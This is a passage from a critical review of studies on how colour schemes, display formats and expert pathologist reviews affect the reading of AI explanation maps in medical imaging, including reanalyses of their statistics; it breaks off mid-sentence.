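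The group with conventional maps was more accurate. The table gives its lead in percentage points, the researchers' 95% interval, and the effect size, which is the lead divided by the typical spread in accuracy between clinicians. The p-values include a correction for running 18 tests.

| Conventional against class colours | Lead (points) | Published interval | Effect size | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
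| All clinicians and cases | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.4 | 1.01 | 0.001 |
| Under 5 years' experience | 9.7 | 8.1 to 9.8 | 1.20 | 0.004 |
| 5 years or more | 4.1 | 3.0 to 8.1 | 0.66 | 0.176 |
| Easier cases | 4.0 | 3.4 to 7.5 | 0.46 | 0.073 |
| Harder cases | 10.3 | 10.1 to 12.3 | 0.64 | 0.010 |
| Finer maps only | 8.3 | 9.1 to 9.6 | 0.83 | 0.007 |
| Coarser maps only | 5.6 | 5.6 to 8.3 | 0.50 | 0.069 |

Famiglini and colleagues attribute the result to familiarity, since doctors who have seen heatmaps before have mostly seen the conventional kind. They add that experienced doctors may cope with either scheme, which would explain the smaller gap in that group.

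The groups also differed in how they learned the model's prediction. Doctors with conventional maps read it as text, while doctors with class-coloured maps had to infer it from the colour. Someone used to ordinary heatmaps could easily take a blue map to mean "nothing important here" when it meant "no fracture". Or the doctors may have understood the colours but given less weight to a prediction that was not written out. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though a third group with class colours and a written prediction would have helped.

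The figures are also less secure than the table suggests. If each group had eight clinicians, it made 144 diagnoses, and a lead of 4.9 points amounts to seven of them. The effect size of 1.01 would usually count as large, but it is large because the clinicians were so similar. It implies a typical spread of about 4.9 points, which is less than one X-ray in 18. An ordinary *t*-test with *n* = 8 per group can be worked out from the effect size *d*:

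$$t = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} = 1.009 \times \sqrt{4} \approx 2.02$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 before correcting for multiple tests, and an interval from roughly −0.3 to 10.1 points. The published interval is only a tenth as wide, spanning 1.0 point, although a single changed diagnosis moves a group's average by 0.7 points.

The resampling procedure is the likely reason. Famiglini and colleagues started with one accuracy value per clinician and enlarged the sample to 100 by drawing repeatedly from those values, while preserving the balance of case difficulty, model accuracy and clinician accuracy. They then estimated uncertainty from the enlarged sample, but the repeated values don't come from new clinicians, so the intervals are too narrow and the p-values too small.

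Four of the 18 published intervals do not contain the difference they were calculated for. With finer maps, for example, the lead was 8.3 points, but the interval runs from 9.1 to 9.6. The paper attributes this to sampling variability, but an interval calculated from a set of answers would normally contain the difference observed in those answers. The overall lead is also inconsistent with the separate leads for finer and coarser maps. Every clinician read nine X-rays with each type of map, so the overall lead should be midway between 8.3 and 5.6, at about 6.9 points.

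The experiment supports only fairly modest conclusions. Class colours showed no sign of the benefit the doctor had expected, and conventional maps did better in all nine comparisons, although these comparisons reuse the same answers. A designer would be unwise to replace a written verdict with a colour code, but it remains unclear whether the colours themselves made any difference. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) goes further, crediting traditional colouring in this experiment with consistently higher accuracy and greater confidence. The experiment's design does not support the accuracy claim, and the confidence results that Famiglini and colleagues describe compare network layers within each group, not colour schemes.

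### Finer and coarser maps

The same experiment compared Grad-CAM maps from the network's last convolutional block, the usual choice, with maps from the block before it, which show finer structures. Each clinician saw nine X-rays with each kind of map.

| Finer against coarser maps | Lead of finer maps (points) | Published interval | Effect size | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians and cases | 4.1 | 4.5 to 5.9 | 0.38 | 0.044 |
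| Under 5 years' experience | 1.3 | −3.7 to 7.5 | 0.10 | 0.672 |
| 5 years or more | 6.9 | 8.0 to 11.9 | 0.86 | 0.037 |
| Easier cases | 7.0 | 9.1 to 9.2 | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| Harder cases | −1.9 | −11.9 to 3.7 | −0.08 | 0.672 |
| Model predicted a fracture | 13.4 | 8.3 to 13.6 | 1.11 | 0.001 |
| Model predicted no fracture | −5.9 | −10.2 to −5.7 | −0.31 | 0.073 |

Famiglini and colleagues suggest that finer maps point to specific landmarks, which experienced doctors know how to use. They illustrate this with a rare fracture that runs from the front of the vertebra to the back. The finer map marked a telltale bend at the front. The coarser map mainly marked the bony projection at the back, which this type of fracture does not involve. Neither map showed the fracture line in the pedicles, the short bridges of bone between the front and back of the vertebra. A doctor needs to see that line to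 classify the fracture correctly.

The example is plausible, but one of the researchers selected it after the experiment. Each X-ray also appeared with only one kind of map, the same for every clinician, so comparing the maps means comparing two different sets of nine X-rays. The researchers checked that clinicians had not rated one set as significantly harder than the other (p = 0.175), but the clinicians gave those ratings after seeing the maps, which could have made a case seem easier or harder. The overall lead is about six diagnoses out of 144, and because 16 people read every X-ray, one unusually tricky image could produce it. The results split by the model's verdict rest on even fewer X-rays, about four or five for each combination of map and verdict.

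The study is therefore a reason to test different layers, but not to prefer finer maps in general. Famiglini and colleagues expect the best layer to vary with the task and the network. Showing each X-ray with one kind of map to half the clinicians and with the other kind to the rest would have removed the problem.

### Outlines, masks and cut-offs

Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, avoided that problem by showing every reader every image in every format. Five trainee radiologists read 249 emergency-department chest X-rays three times, at least a month apart. A commercial detection tool marked suspected abnormalities with an outline and a numerical confidence score, with a heatmap whose colour represented that score, or with both. The order of the formats was random. A senior radiologist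 had set the correct answers with the help of CT scans.

| Display | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 68.2% | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Heatmap | 70.3% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Both | 71.5% | 77.0% | 67.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays on which the reader correctly identified at least one important abnormality. The combined display beat the outline on all three measures (p = 0.007, 0.037 and 0.004). The heatmap alone beat the outline only on abnormalities found (p = 0.043), and the combined display was not significantly better than the heatmap. Specificity stayed at about 89% in every format, so the extra detections did not bring noticeably more false alarms.

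These gains are small but fairly believable. Five readers each read 162 abnormal X-rays, so a 3.3-point gain in sensitivity is about 27 of 810 readings. The main uncertainty is whether five trainees from one hospital, all co-authors of the paper, represent other radiologists. The formats also showed confidence differently, with a number beside the outline and colour in the heatmap. Hong and colleagues think that colour draws attention to the marked area but may lead readers to neglect findings in a low-confidence colour, and that an outline offsets this. The experiment did not test that explanation separately.

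The tool alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, well above the readers' sensitivity with any display format. The readers must have dismissed many of the tool's correct detections, and changing the format led them to accept only a few more.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, varied the display more systematically, but with laypeople and photographs. They recruited 49 people online and 41 college students, and assigned 30 people to each of three displays: a mask, which shows only the areas scoring above a cut-off; contours, which draw lines at five levels of the score; and a heatmap, which gives every score its own colour. Each person judged 60 Grad-CAM maps. They saw nine versions of each map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and selected all those that captured the object in the photograph.

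When a map fitted its object poorly, the type of display made little difference to how many versions viewers accepted. As the fit improved, viewers accepted more versions with heatmaps and contours than with masks. Zhao and colleagues measured fit by intersection over union, the area shared by map and object divided by the total area they cover. In their statistical model, a rise of 0.3 in this measure was associated with about 2.4 more accepted versions out of nine for heatmaps and 2.6 for contours, but only 1.3 for masks. A mask shows every area above the cut-off as equally important, whereas the other displays let viewers discount faint areas that miss the object.

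Viewers were also more lenient towards maps that covered too much than towards maps that covered too little, accepting an average of 3.6 versions of an overestimating map and 2.4 of an underestimating one. The researchers classed a map as overestimating if its highlighted area covered at least three quarters of the object but no more than a quarter of that area lay on the object. They set the cut-off for highlighting halfway between the map's lowest and highest scores. If pathologists are similarly lenient, they may approve a map that spreads well beyond a tumour as long as the tumour is inside it.

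People favoured high cut-offs, which shrink the highlighted area, for maps that covered too much, and low cut-offs for maps that covered too little. For heatmaps, the lower end of the colour range had the greatest influence. Someone who adjusts the cut-off separately for each image could therefore win approval for a map without changing its scores. Fixing the cut-off before an expert review would prevent this.

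Zhao and colleagues asked only whether a map matched an object, so their results concern judgements of localisation, not of faithfulness.

### Rainbow scales and their alternatives

The clearest evidence against rainbow colours in a medical task comes from a study of artery visualizations rather than explanation maps. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011) asked 21 medical students to mark everywhere that blood exerts unusually little friction on the wall of a coronary artery, a warning sign for dangerous deposits. The friction values came from simulations of real patients' arteries. One group saw them on a rainbow scale and the other on a diverging scale from red to black. Both groups worked with flat diagrams and three-dimensional models.

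Students found about 47% more of the low-friction regions in the flat diagrams with the diverging scale than with the rainbow scale, and about 82% more in the three-dimensional models. Students made only six false detections in the whole experiment, so the gain did not come from marking more places indiscriminately. In the flat diagrams, students with the rainbow scale finished in 47 seconds instead of 65, but they found fewer regions, and the time per region found did not differ significantly. In the three-dimensional models, students with the diverging scale took about half as long per region.

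Those are large effects for a change of colours, although part of the gain may come from where the red was. Based on interviews before the experiment, Borkin and colleagues recommended red for the regions of greatest interest, which here are the low values. Conventional rainbow scales put red at the high end. High scores usually matter most on an explanation map, so a rainbow scale may do less harm there. The arteries were also shown without a photograph or tissue image underneath, so the study could not test overlays on stained slides, where the stain's own colours interfere with those of the map.

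Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, compared the rainbow scale with a display that adds no colour but keeps important parts of a photograph sharp and blurs the rest. They expected blurring to have the advantages of preserving the image's colours and making unimportant areas less distracting. They recruited 656 people online and excluded 25 who answered too quickly. The remaining 631 guessed which of two categories an image classifier had chosen for each of 150 photographs. Of these participants, 203 saw blurred maps, 209 saw semitransparent rainbow maps and the rest saw no map.

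Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between blurring and rainbow colours. When the classifier was wrong, either display multiplied the odds of a correct guess by about 1.5. When it was right, blurring reduced the odds to about 0.61 times their original value, and rainbow colours to about 0.54 times. Both displays apparently made people more likely to suspect a mistake. Suspecting mistakes was a good strategy in this experiment, because the classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs, but it would be a poor one with an accurate clinical model.

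The lack of a significant difference is informative because the sample was large. But most people can recognise a barn in a partly blurred picture, whereas a pathologist may need to see the texture of a nucleus in an area that the display would blur. This result on photographs is therefore weak support for using the display on slides.

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Cividis, a colour map designed for people with colour vision deficiency, helps them read explanations. They recruited 455 people online without selecting for medical training. Seventy-eight reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 photographs with explanation maps and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The maps used Cividis and two common diverging scales, BWR and Coolwarm.

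Participants were right 51.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Labarta and colleagues report that accuracy did not differ between colour maps, but the tests they list compare people with and without impairments on each colour map, not one colour map with another. Even a direct comparison would be unlikely to show that one display makes the task easier if hardly anyone can do it.

People with impairments reported less confidence, more effort and less efficiency with every colour scale, and the gap was widest with Coolwarm and narrowest with BWR. For efficiency, the effect sizes were 0.25 for BWR, 0.52 for Cividis and 0.69 for Coolwarm. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person without an impairment would give the better efficiency rating about 63%, 76% and 85% of the time, respectively, counting ties as half. Labarta and colleagues conclude that accessible colours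 can widen the gap.

This conclusion is shaky because the researchers did not test whether the gaps differed. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are also too large for the stated sample. A confidence gap of 0.46 between groups of 377 and 78 people should give a p-value far below 0.0001, but the paper lists 0.0016. Those comparisons probably used only a fraction of the participants. The study doesn't support the hope that Cividis closes the gap, but it doesn't establish that Cividis widens it.

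### What viewers prefer

Before their experiment, Borkin and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and researchers, and all but one liked the rainbow scale best. They were used to it, found it attractive and thought it made values easy to read. In the experiment, students who used the rainbow scale missed many more regions but rated their own performance about the same as students who used the other scale did, so asking users which display works for them would not have uncovered the problem.

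Confidence and accuracy were similarly mismatched in the fracture study. Doctors with class-coloured maps were significantly more confident when the maps were finer, but their accuracy rose by 2.7 points, which was not significant. Doctors with conventional maps became significantly more accurate, by 5.5 points, without a clear rise in confidence. According to the paper's discussion, physicians also found conventional maps significantly more useful, but the intervals in its analysis of usefulness overlapped.

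Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 28 physicians and five medical students about chest X-ray displays. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated a simple box around the finding well above a heatmap:

| Statement | No explanation | Heatmap | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 |
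| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 |
| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 |

Heatmaps scored below no explanation on three of the four questions. Wagner and Schlippe conclude that heatmaps slow down diagnosis, but they base this on participants' opinions about speed, not on measured times. Heatmaps were also associated with the most false diagnoses, but each display was shown with only one correct and one incorrect model diagnosis, so the particular cases may explain this. Hong and colleagues measured performance on the same X-rays and found that the plain outline was the weakest display. A box is not quite an outline, and the participants differed, but the contrast is a reason not to choose a display by its popularity.

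Preferences also vary by profession. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (2023), 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heatmap for chest X-rays, while 69% of radiologists preferred a greyscale one. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted an uncluttered screen, and wanted to form their own impression before switching the heatmap on and off over the original image. Switching the overlay off restores the image's full contrast, so it avoids much of the difficulty of choosing an opacity. None of the experiments described here tested different opacities with clinicians.

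Readers sometimes prefer the display that gives the most accurate results. Three of Hong and colleagues' five readers liked the combined display best, and it gave the highest average accuracy. It also received the highest rating for visual fatigue, which could matter more over a full working day than in a reading experiment. Comfort is a legitimate reason to choose between displays that perform equally well.

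When researchers change a display at an expert's request, they can easily mistake better readability for better agreement with the expert. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) had a radiologist grade 116 attention maps of chest X-rays by how well the hottest area matched the disease. After feedback about readability, the researchers recoloured 12 of the maps with the high-contrast Jet scale and had them graded again. A better second grade could mean that the radiologist could now see where the map pointed, but it could also reflect a second look at the same case or the researchers' choice of those 12 cases. The comparison would have been fairer if the radiologist had graded both versions in random order without knowing which was revised.

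## How pathologists and cell biologists review maps

In an expert review, pathologists or cell biologists judge whether a model's maps make sense. Published reviews differ in who picks the maps, what the reviewers know about each case and whether they have to give a score, so a favourable verdict is stronger evidence in some reviews than in others.

### From chosen figures to consensus

In the simplest kind of review, researchers interpret a few of their own figures. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues did this in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs with Monte Carlo dropout* (2026), alongside a much larger expert review. They trained three small networks to sort white blood cells into nine types and averaged the networks' Grad-CAM maps. They tested the model on 2,000 cells from a second collection and showed the map of one cell for each of five types. In their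 view, these maps confirmed that the model's decisions are based on biologically meaningful features.

Five maps can show that the software works and what an overlay looks like, but they are poor evidence about the other 1,995 cells, especially when the people who built the model also choose the examples. Maps of the roughly 6% of cells the model misclassified might have been the most instructive.

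Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology*, trained attention models to sort biopsy slides into normal tissue, Barrett's oesophagus without dysplasia (precancerous change), Barrett's with dysplasia, and cancer. Barrett's is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that sometimes progresses through dysplasia to cancer. The researchers randomly selected one slide of each kind from those that their five best models had classified correctly. A pathologist who had helped to make the original diagnoses scored each model's heatmaps from 1 to 5 for alignment with the relevant tissue, and added comments. Some models' heatmaps were more tightly focused than others, and the heatmaps covered the relevant structures only partly.

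Using the same four slides for all five models made the comparison fair. But by leaving out wrong predictions, the researchers excluded the cases where a map might have revealed a problem. The five models' averaged predictions identified only 52% of the slides with dysplasia, so a dysplastic slide that all five classified correctly was probably an easy one.

A second pathologist and some blinding make a review more credible. In *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attention model to predict survival from slides of liver cancer. Two pathologists, who knew neither the patients' outcomes nor the model's predictions, independently checked whether the regions the map highlighted most strongly matched features such as dense tumour, dead tissue or invaded connective tissue.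 They resolved disagreements by discussion and did not give scores.

The blinding kept the pathologists from fitting their interpretation to a known outcome, but Wu and colleagues don't state how many slides the pathologists reviewed or how often they disagreed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the heatmaps matched on nearly every slide or on half of them. The list of relevant features was also broad. According to the caption of the example figure, the hot patches showed a tissue reaction and immune cells in a patient who died, and a dividing cell and dead tissue in one who survived. Dividing cells and dead tissue usually accompany aggressive tumours, so one might have expected the reverse. The mismatch need not be a fault, because attention weights have no sign, but it suggests that almost any hot region in a tumour could match something on the list.

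### Scoring many maps

Kazemi and colleagues ran a second, stronger review. They randomly selected 35 heatmaps of slides with dysplasia or cancer, whether or not the model had classified the slide correctly. A board-certified pathologist, an experienced resident and a junior resident scored every heatmap independently. They could consult the slide and its pathology report, but did not know which model had produced the heatmap or what it had predicted.

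The average score was 3.47 out of 5. The reviewers found that the models gave too little weight to dysplasia and too much to dead tissue, inflammation, fibrin (a clotting protein) and connective tissue. In some misclassified cases, the heatmap still highlighted relevant tissue, which suggests that the model weighted the right area but assigned the wrong category.

Because all three people scored the same heatmaps, the researchers could measure agreement. The intraclass correlation was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.81. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the heatmaps, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. The published figure describes the average of three raters. The corresponding value for a single rater, *ρ*<sub>1</sub>, follows from the value for three, *ρ*<sub>3</sub>:

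$$\rho_1=\frac{\rho_3}{3-2\rho_3}=\frac{0.651}{3-1.302}\approx 0.38$$

So more than half of the variation in one person's scores would be unrelated to the heatmaps. The interval for a single rater is about 0.16 to 0.59. Two of the three raters were still in training, and specialists might agree more closely. Even so, the figure is a reason for caution about reviews that depend on one pathologist.

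The white blood cell study covered more maps but cannot provide such a figure. Mehmood and colleagues recruited three haematopathologists (pathologists who specialise in blood) from different institutions and gave each of them 50 different maps. The screen displayed the cell, the overlay, the predicted type and the model's confidence, but not the true type. The raters scored five statements from 1 to 5:

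| Statement | Average score | Scores of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The map focuses on diagnostically relevant regions | 4.3 | 86% |
| The highlighted regions are meaningful for classification | 4.1 | 82% |
| The map increases my trust in the prediction | 3.8 | 68% |
| The map provides enough information for diagnosis | 3.6 | 62% |
| The map is useful in the clinical workflow | 4.0 | 78% |

No two raters saw the same map, so it is impossible to tell whether a rater's high scores reflect generosity or good maps. The researchers chose this arrangement to cover as many cells as possible, but a small overlap would have reduced coverage only a little. If each rater had scored 15 shared maps and 35 others, the same 150 ratings would have covered 120 different cells and allowed a measure of agreement.

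The raters also imagined the region they would use for diagnosis and estimated its intersection over union with each map. They put 112 maps (74.7%) above 0.7 ("strong" agreement), 28 (18.7%) between 0.5 and 0.7, 8 (5.3%) between 0.3 and 0.5, and 2 (1.3%) below 0.3.

These numbers are estimates, because nobody drew a region for this rating. Intersection over union is also hard to judge by eye. Suppose the map and the imagined region each cover 100 squares and share 80 of them. Together they cover 120 squares, so the value is 80/120, or 0.67, which counts as moderate. A rater who notices that four fifths of each region overlaps could call the agreement strong. Seeing the map can also shift the imagined region towards the colours on the screen, and nobody can detect the shift without a drawing. In a separate test of 100 cells, one haematopathologist did outline features on the images.

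Mehmood and colleagues deliberately included 15 wrong predictions among the 150 maps. This was sensible because a random sample from a model with 99% accuracy would have contained only one or two. After rating the maps, the raters learned the true cell type and reported whether the map had changed their trust in the prediction. Their trust fell in nine of the 15 wrong cases and stayed the same or rose in the other six. The researchers describe the nine as errors that the raters correctly flagged, but the raters had already seen the correct answer, which is reason enough to trust a wrong prediction less. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that trust fell in only 1.3% of all cases, or two of the 150 maps, which conflicts with the count of nine.

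Mehmood and colleagues caution that agreement with experts cannot show that Grad-CAM reflects the network's decision process. They treat the review as evidence that the maps are plausible.

### Pathologists as users

Some studies ask pathologists which explanations they would like to use, not whether a particular model relies on sensible features. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025) compared five explanation methods at the University Hospital of Augsburg. The model assigned Gleason grades, which classify prostate cancer by its growth pattern, to small tiles of tissue. The researchers chose ten slides on which the model's grading was generally accurate, and fifteen pathologists each assessed between one and five of them, giving 44 evaluations.

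For each method, the pathologists saw two overlays. A general overlay averaged the scores over all classes and ran from blue to red. A class overlay showed the scores for particular grades in those grades' colours.

The pathologists ranked Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to handle several objects of the same class better, first in 66% of the evaluations. It averaged 3.52 out of 5 for marking areas of interest precisely, compared with 2.86 to 2.91 for the three methods that score individual pixels. In 29 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 they agreed that the explanations made the model more trustworthy.

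During the study, the researchers noticed that the general overlay for ordinary Grad-CAM was inverted, so it highlighted the regions that should have been faint. Grad-CAM still ranked second. The pathologists also indicated which overlay they preferred for each method. They chose the general one in 11 of 44 answers for Grad-CAM, where it was inverted, and in 13 of 44 for Grad-CAM++, where it was correct.

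Manz and colleagues suggest that pathologists simply like methods that highlight broad regions. Many of them also probably didn't notice the inversion. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers report no fault in Grad-CAM's class overlay, which may account for its ratings. Grad-CAM also drew eight negative comments, compared with four for Grad-CAM++, so some people may have sensed a problem. Still, inversion is about as serious a fault as a map can have, and it had little apparent effect on the scores.

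The class overlay had a different weakness, which was that the placement of colour depended on the model's predictions as well as on the explanation method. To make the overlay easier to read, the researchers left out every tile where the model gave the class a probability below 30%. On slides that the model graded accurately, leaving out these tiles would help any method mark the right areas. The pathologists found it hard to distinguish the classification from its explanation, and some thought that red in the general overlay, which meant high importance, indicated malignancy.

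Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, surveyed reactions to a wider range of explanations, including explanation maps, the influence of named concepts, typical examples, altered images that would change the prediction, and scores for how far to trust the model. Their example task was estimating the share of cells that carry Ki-67, a marker of cell division. According to lecture slides from Masaryk University's *Explainable AI*, the 25 respondents were 12 consultants, six researchers, four trainees and three technicians.

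The respondents clearly preferred visual explanations. Evans and colleagues conclude that developers of explanations for medicine face dilemmas, and they propose principles for safer and more effective designs. The Augsburg results illustrate one such dilemma, since a display can become easier to read because it leaves out information or adds the model's verdict. Surveys like these are a good way to learn what pathologists can read and would be willing to use, but they provide little evidence about whether a map is right, particularly if the model is right on every slide in the survey.

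### Matching the map to known tissue patterns

Gallo, Krajňanský and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding light on the black box of a neural network*, assessed maps by counting specific tissue patterns, which is more informative than a vague verdict that a map "looks sensible". They first listed the features that pathologists use to recognise prostate cancer and benign tissue. For example, cancerous glands often have a single layer of cells, while normal glands have two.

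They then covered small squares of each patch, about 26 micrometres wide, and recorded how the network's output changed. If *f*(*P*) is the raw output for patch *P* and *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the same patch with one square blacked out, the square's score is

$$s_{ij}=2\,\sigma\big(f(P)-f(P_{ij})\big)-1,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A square with a positive score is evidence for cancer, and one with a negative score is evidence against it. If covering a square lowers the raw output from 3 to 1, the score is about 0.76. A drop from 10 to 8 gives the same score, although the predicted probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99966. Scores based directly on probabilities would have made the second square look irrelevant.

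The researchers averaged the overlapping patches into a map of each slide and sampled 646 points with strong scores from 87 test slides, with no more than 20 points from any slide. They recorded which tissue pattern lay at each point and whether the point was inside the tumour:

| Type of point | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supports cancer, inside the tumour | 253 | 39.1% |
| Supports cancer, outside the tumour | 107 | 16.5% |
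| Counts against cancer, outside the tumour | 273 | 42.2% |
| Counts against cancer, inside the tumour | 0 | 0% |
| No recognisable pattern | 13 | 2.0% |

The 107 points outside the tumour lay on benign structures that resemble cancer, such as small blood vessels whose lining looks like the wall of a small gland. This suggests that the network responds to a simple visual pattern, such as a ring of nuclei around a hole, and lacks the context to distinguish a vessel from a gland. Reviewing only tumours would not have revealed this problem, and Gallo and colleagues recommend that similar studies include benign tissue that resembles cancer.

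The patterns also changed with tumour grade. In the lowest-grade tumours, 52 of the 67 supporting points inside the tumour lay on a single row of nuclei. In the highest-grade group, only 2 of 29 did, and densely packed nuclei were the most common pattern. Pathologists would expect this, because high-grade tumours lose their glandular structure.

The researchers matched 14 features on the pathologists' list to the network's patterns, three of them only indirectly, and failed to match six. (The text gives a total of 23 features, but the published lists contain 20.) Three of the unmatched features require finer detail than the images offered, and the other three are materials inside the glands, such as blue mucin and crystals. A reviewer who only approved or rejected maps could not have produced this list of differences.

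The finding that 98% of points matched a pattern is less impressive because Gallo and colleagues defined the seven patterns after looking at their maps, and some of the patterns are very common. The largest group, with 162 points, was pink tissue with few nuclei, which describes much of the ordinary connective tissue in a prostate. They did not classify random points with weak scores, so it is unknown how many of those would also have matched. They also don't report hiding the map's colour during classification, and knowing that a point supports cancer could influence whether someone sees a row of nuclei as single or double. The test slides with cancer came from only ten patients. A stronger test would apply the seven definitions unchanged to new slides and include random points, with the scores hidden.

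### Why an expected-looking map passes

An explanation map leaves plenty of room for confirmation bias because it shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not which property of that part. Viewers fill in the property from their own expertise, so a haematopathologist who sees a highlighted nucleus will think of its shape or the texture of its chromatin (the packed DNA), because she would use those features herself.

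An expert can usually supply a reason for other patterns too. Mehmood and colleagues expected their model to rely on the large, immature nuclei of blasts, the cells that multiply in leukaemia, and report strong activation there. In lymphoblasts, 75% of the map's intensity fell on the nucleus. In myeloblasts, only 28% did, while 67% fell on the surrounding cytoplasm, a pattern they describe as reflecting diagnostic relevance. Both interpretations may be correct, but if highlighting either part of the cell counts in the model's favour, it is hard to imagine a map of a blast that would count against it.

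Selection adds to the problem because researchers tend to publish clear maps of correct predictions. The reviews in Augsburg and the first Barrett's review also used cases that the model handled well. When the prediction is right, a reviewer has little reason to be suspicious, and a map that highlights the diseased tissue seems to explain it. But the same method might highlight the same tissue when the model is wrong.

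Reviewers also don't usually know how a worthless map would have scored. Each image in the white blood cell study contains a single cropped cell, so any smooth blob near the middle would probably land on the cell and often on its nucleus. Mehmood and colleagues report that 95% of the map's intensity fell within the cell, and the raters approved of the regions. But without comparison maps, it is unclear whether such a blob would also have scored 4.3 or only 2, and therefore how much credit the model deserves.

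Most reviewers see the map before they have said where they would look. A pathologist who does this can accept a highlighted region that she would never have chosen, and she may sincerely believe that she would have chosen it. Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the more she knows about a tissue, the more reasons she can find for a region to matter.

### What experts contribute

Expert review can still be useful despite these weaknesses, and it is fairly quick. The haematopathologists spent four to six hours on 50 maps, or about five to seven minutes per map, and needed no special equipment. The sessions in Augsburg took 60 to 90 minutes. A research group could run such a review before starting a clinical trial and repeat it whenever the model changes.

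Reviewers do catch some faults. In the Barrett's study, they noticed that models focused on dead tissue and inflammation, and the haematopathologists commented on maps that were too diffuse or highlighted debris. The inverted overlay shows that reviewers can miss gross faults, but an attentive pathologist would probably notice if a model consistently highlighted pen marks or the edge of the slide.

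Experts also know things that no automatic score includes. A program can calculate that a highlighted point lies outside the tumour, but it takes a pathologist to recognise that the point is on a blood vessel that resembles a small cancerous gland. Developers can act on that observation, for example by adding more vessels to the training data. In another example from Gallo and colleagues, the network marked scattered islands of tumour correctly but still gave a low cancer score, apparently because the connective tissue around them counted strongly against cancer. A pathologist can judge whether this growth pattern is rare or common in such tumours.

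The Pathologist, a trade magazine, argued in 2026 that overlays let pathologists see and challenge a model's reasoning, whereas a bare probability is easy to accept passively. This is reasonable if the overlay reflects the model's reasoning, but attention heatmaps in particular may not, in which case the pathologist is challenging an image that has little to do with the prediction.

### Getting more from a review

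The size of a review limits what it can rule out. Suppose reviewers examine *n* randomly chosen maps, would recognise a certain fault whenever it appeared, and find none. With 95% confidence, the fault affects no more than this share of all maps:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Maps reviewed without finding the fault | Share of maps that could still have it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 150 | 2% |

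Even if four reviewed maps show no faults, half of the maps in the collection could therefore still be faulty. Maps from the same patient or laboratory tend to share faults, so the true upper limit on the share of faulty maps is usually higher than the calculated one. This limit cannot be calculated from hand-picked examples.

Reviewing a larger sample of maps doesn't help with faults that reviewers cannot see. If one laboratory supplied most of the leukaemia samples and its stain was slightly bluer, a model could learn the shade. The maps would highlight the nucleus because that is where the stain is, so all 150 would look excellent. Two pathologists in consensus would miss the shortcut, and counting tissue patterns wouldn't reveal it either, since the important points would still lie on nuclei. Finding it requires changing the colour and checking whether the prediction changes.

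A few simple changes would make reviews more informative. The most valuable may be to have reviewers draw the regions they consider important before they see the map. *The Pathologist* recommends a similar order for clinical work, in which pathologists reach their own judgement before they see the AI result. The drawing records the reviewer's initial opinion, so any later change is visible, and the team can measure the drawing's overlap with the map instead of estimating it. This takes more time, so a team might ask for drawings on 30 maps and collect quick ratings for the rest. Drawing first makes the judgement of plausibility independent of the map, but it does not show what the model used.

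Mixing control maps in with the real ones would help in interpreting reviewers' ratings. One control is a map from a copy of the model with randomised weights, which has learned nothing about the disease. If the real maps average 4.3 and the controls 2.0, reviewers are responding to something that training produced. If the controls average 4.1, the real maps' high rating is almost no evidence about the trained model. Both kinds of map need the same scaling, colours and smoothing so that reviewers can't tell them apart by style. Randomised models sometimes produce obvious noise, so a harder control would also be useful, such as the map of one cell laid over another cell of the same type. This would test whether reviewers notice a map's details or only its general position.

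Teams should also decide in advance how to select cases, include enough wrong predictions to compare with the right ones, and collect ratings before revealing the correct answers. In the white blood cell study, asking about trust before disclosing the true cell type would have shown whether the maps helped anyone suspect an error.

All reviewers should score at least some of the same maps, with the individual scores published before any discussion. If three pathologists disagree about where the important tissue is, a map cannot match all of them, and a low score may reflect the difficulty of the task more than a fault in the model. Readers cannot see this disagreement if reviewers reach a consensus in private, or if the scores are averaged across reviewers who never saw the same map.

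## Comparing maps with regions drawn by experts

When an expert draws the region that should matter, software can compare the drawing with the map and calculate a score. This replaces a reviewer's impression with a measurement, but the score depends on the formula, the cut-off for what counts as highlighted, and who drew the region.

### Turning a drawing and a map into a score

The most common measure is intersection over union (IoU). If *H* is the set of highlighted pixels and *E* the set of pixels in the expert's region,

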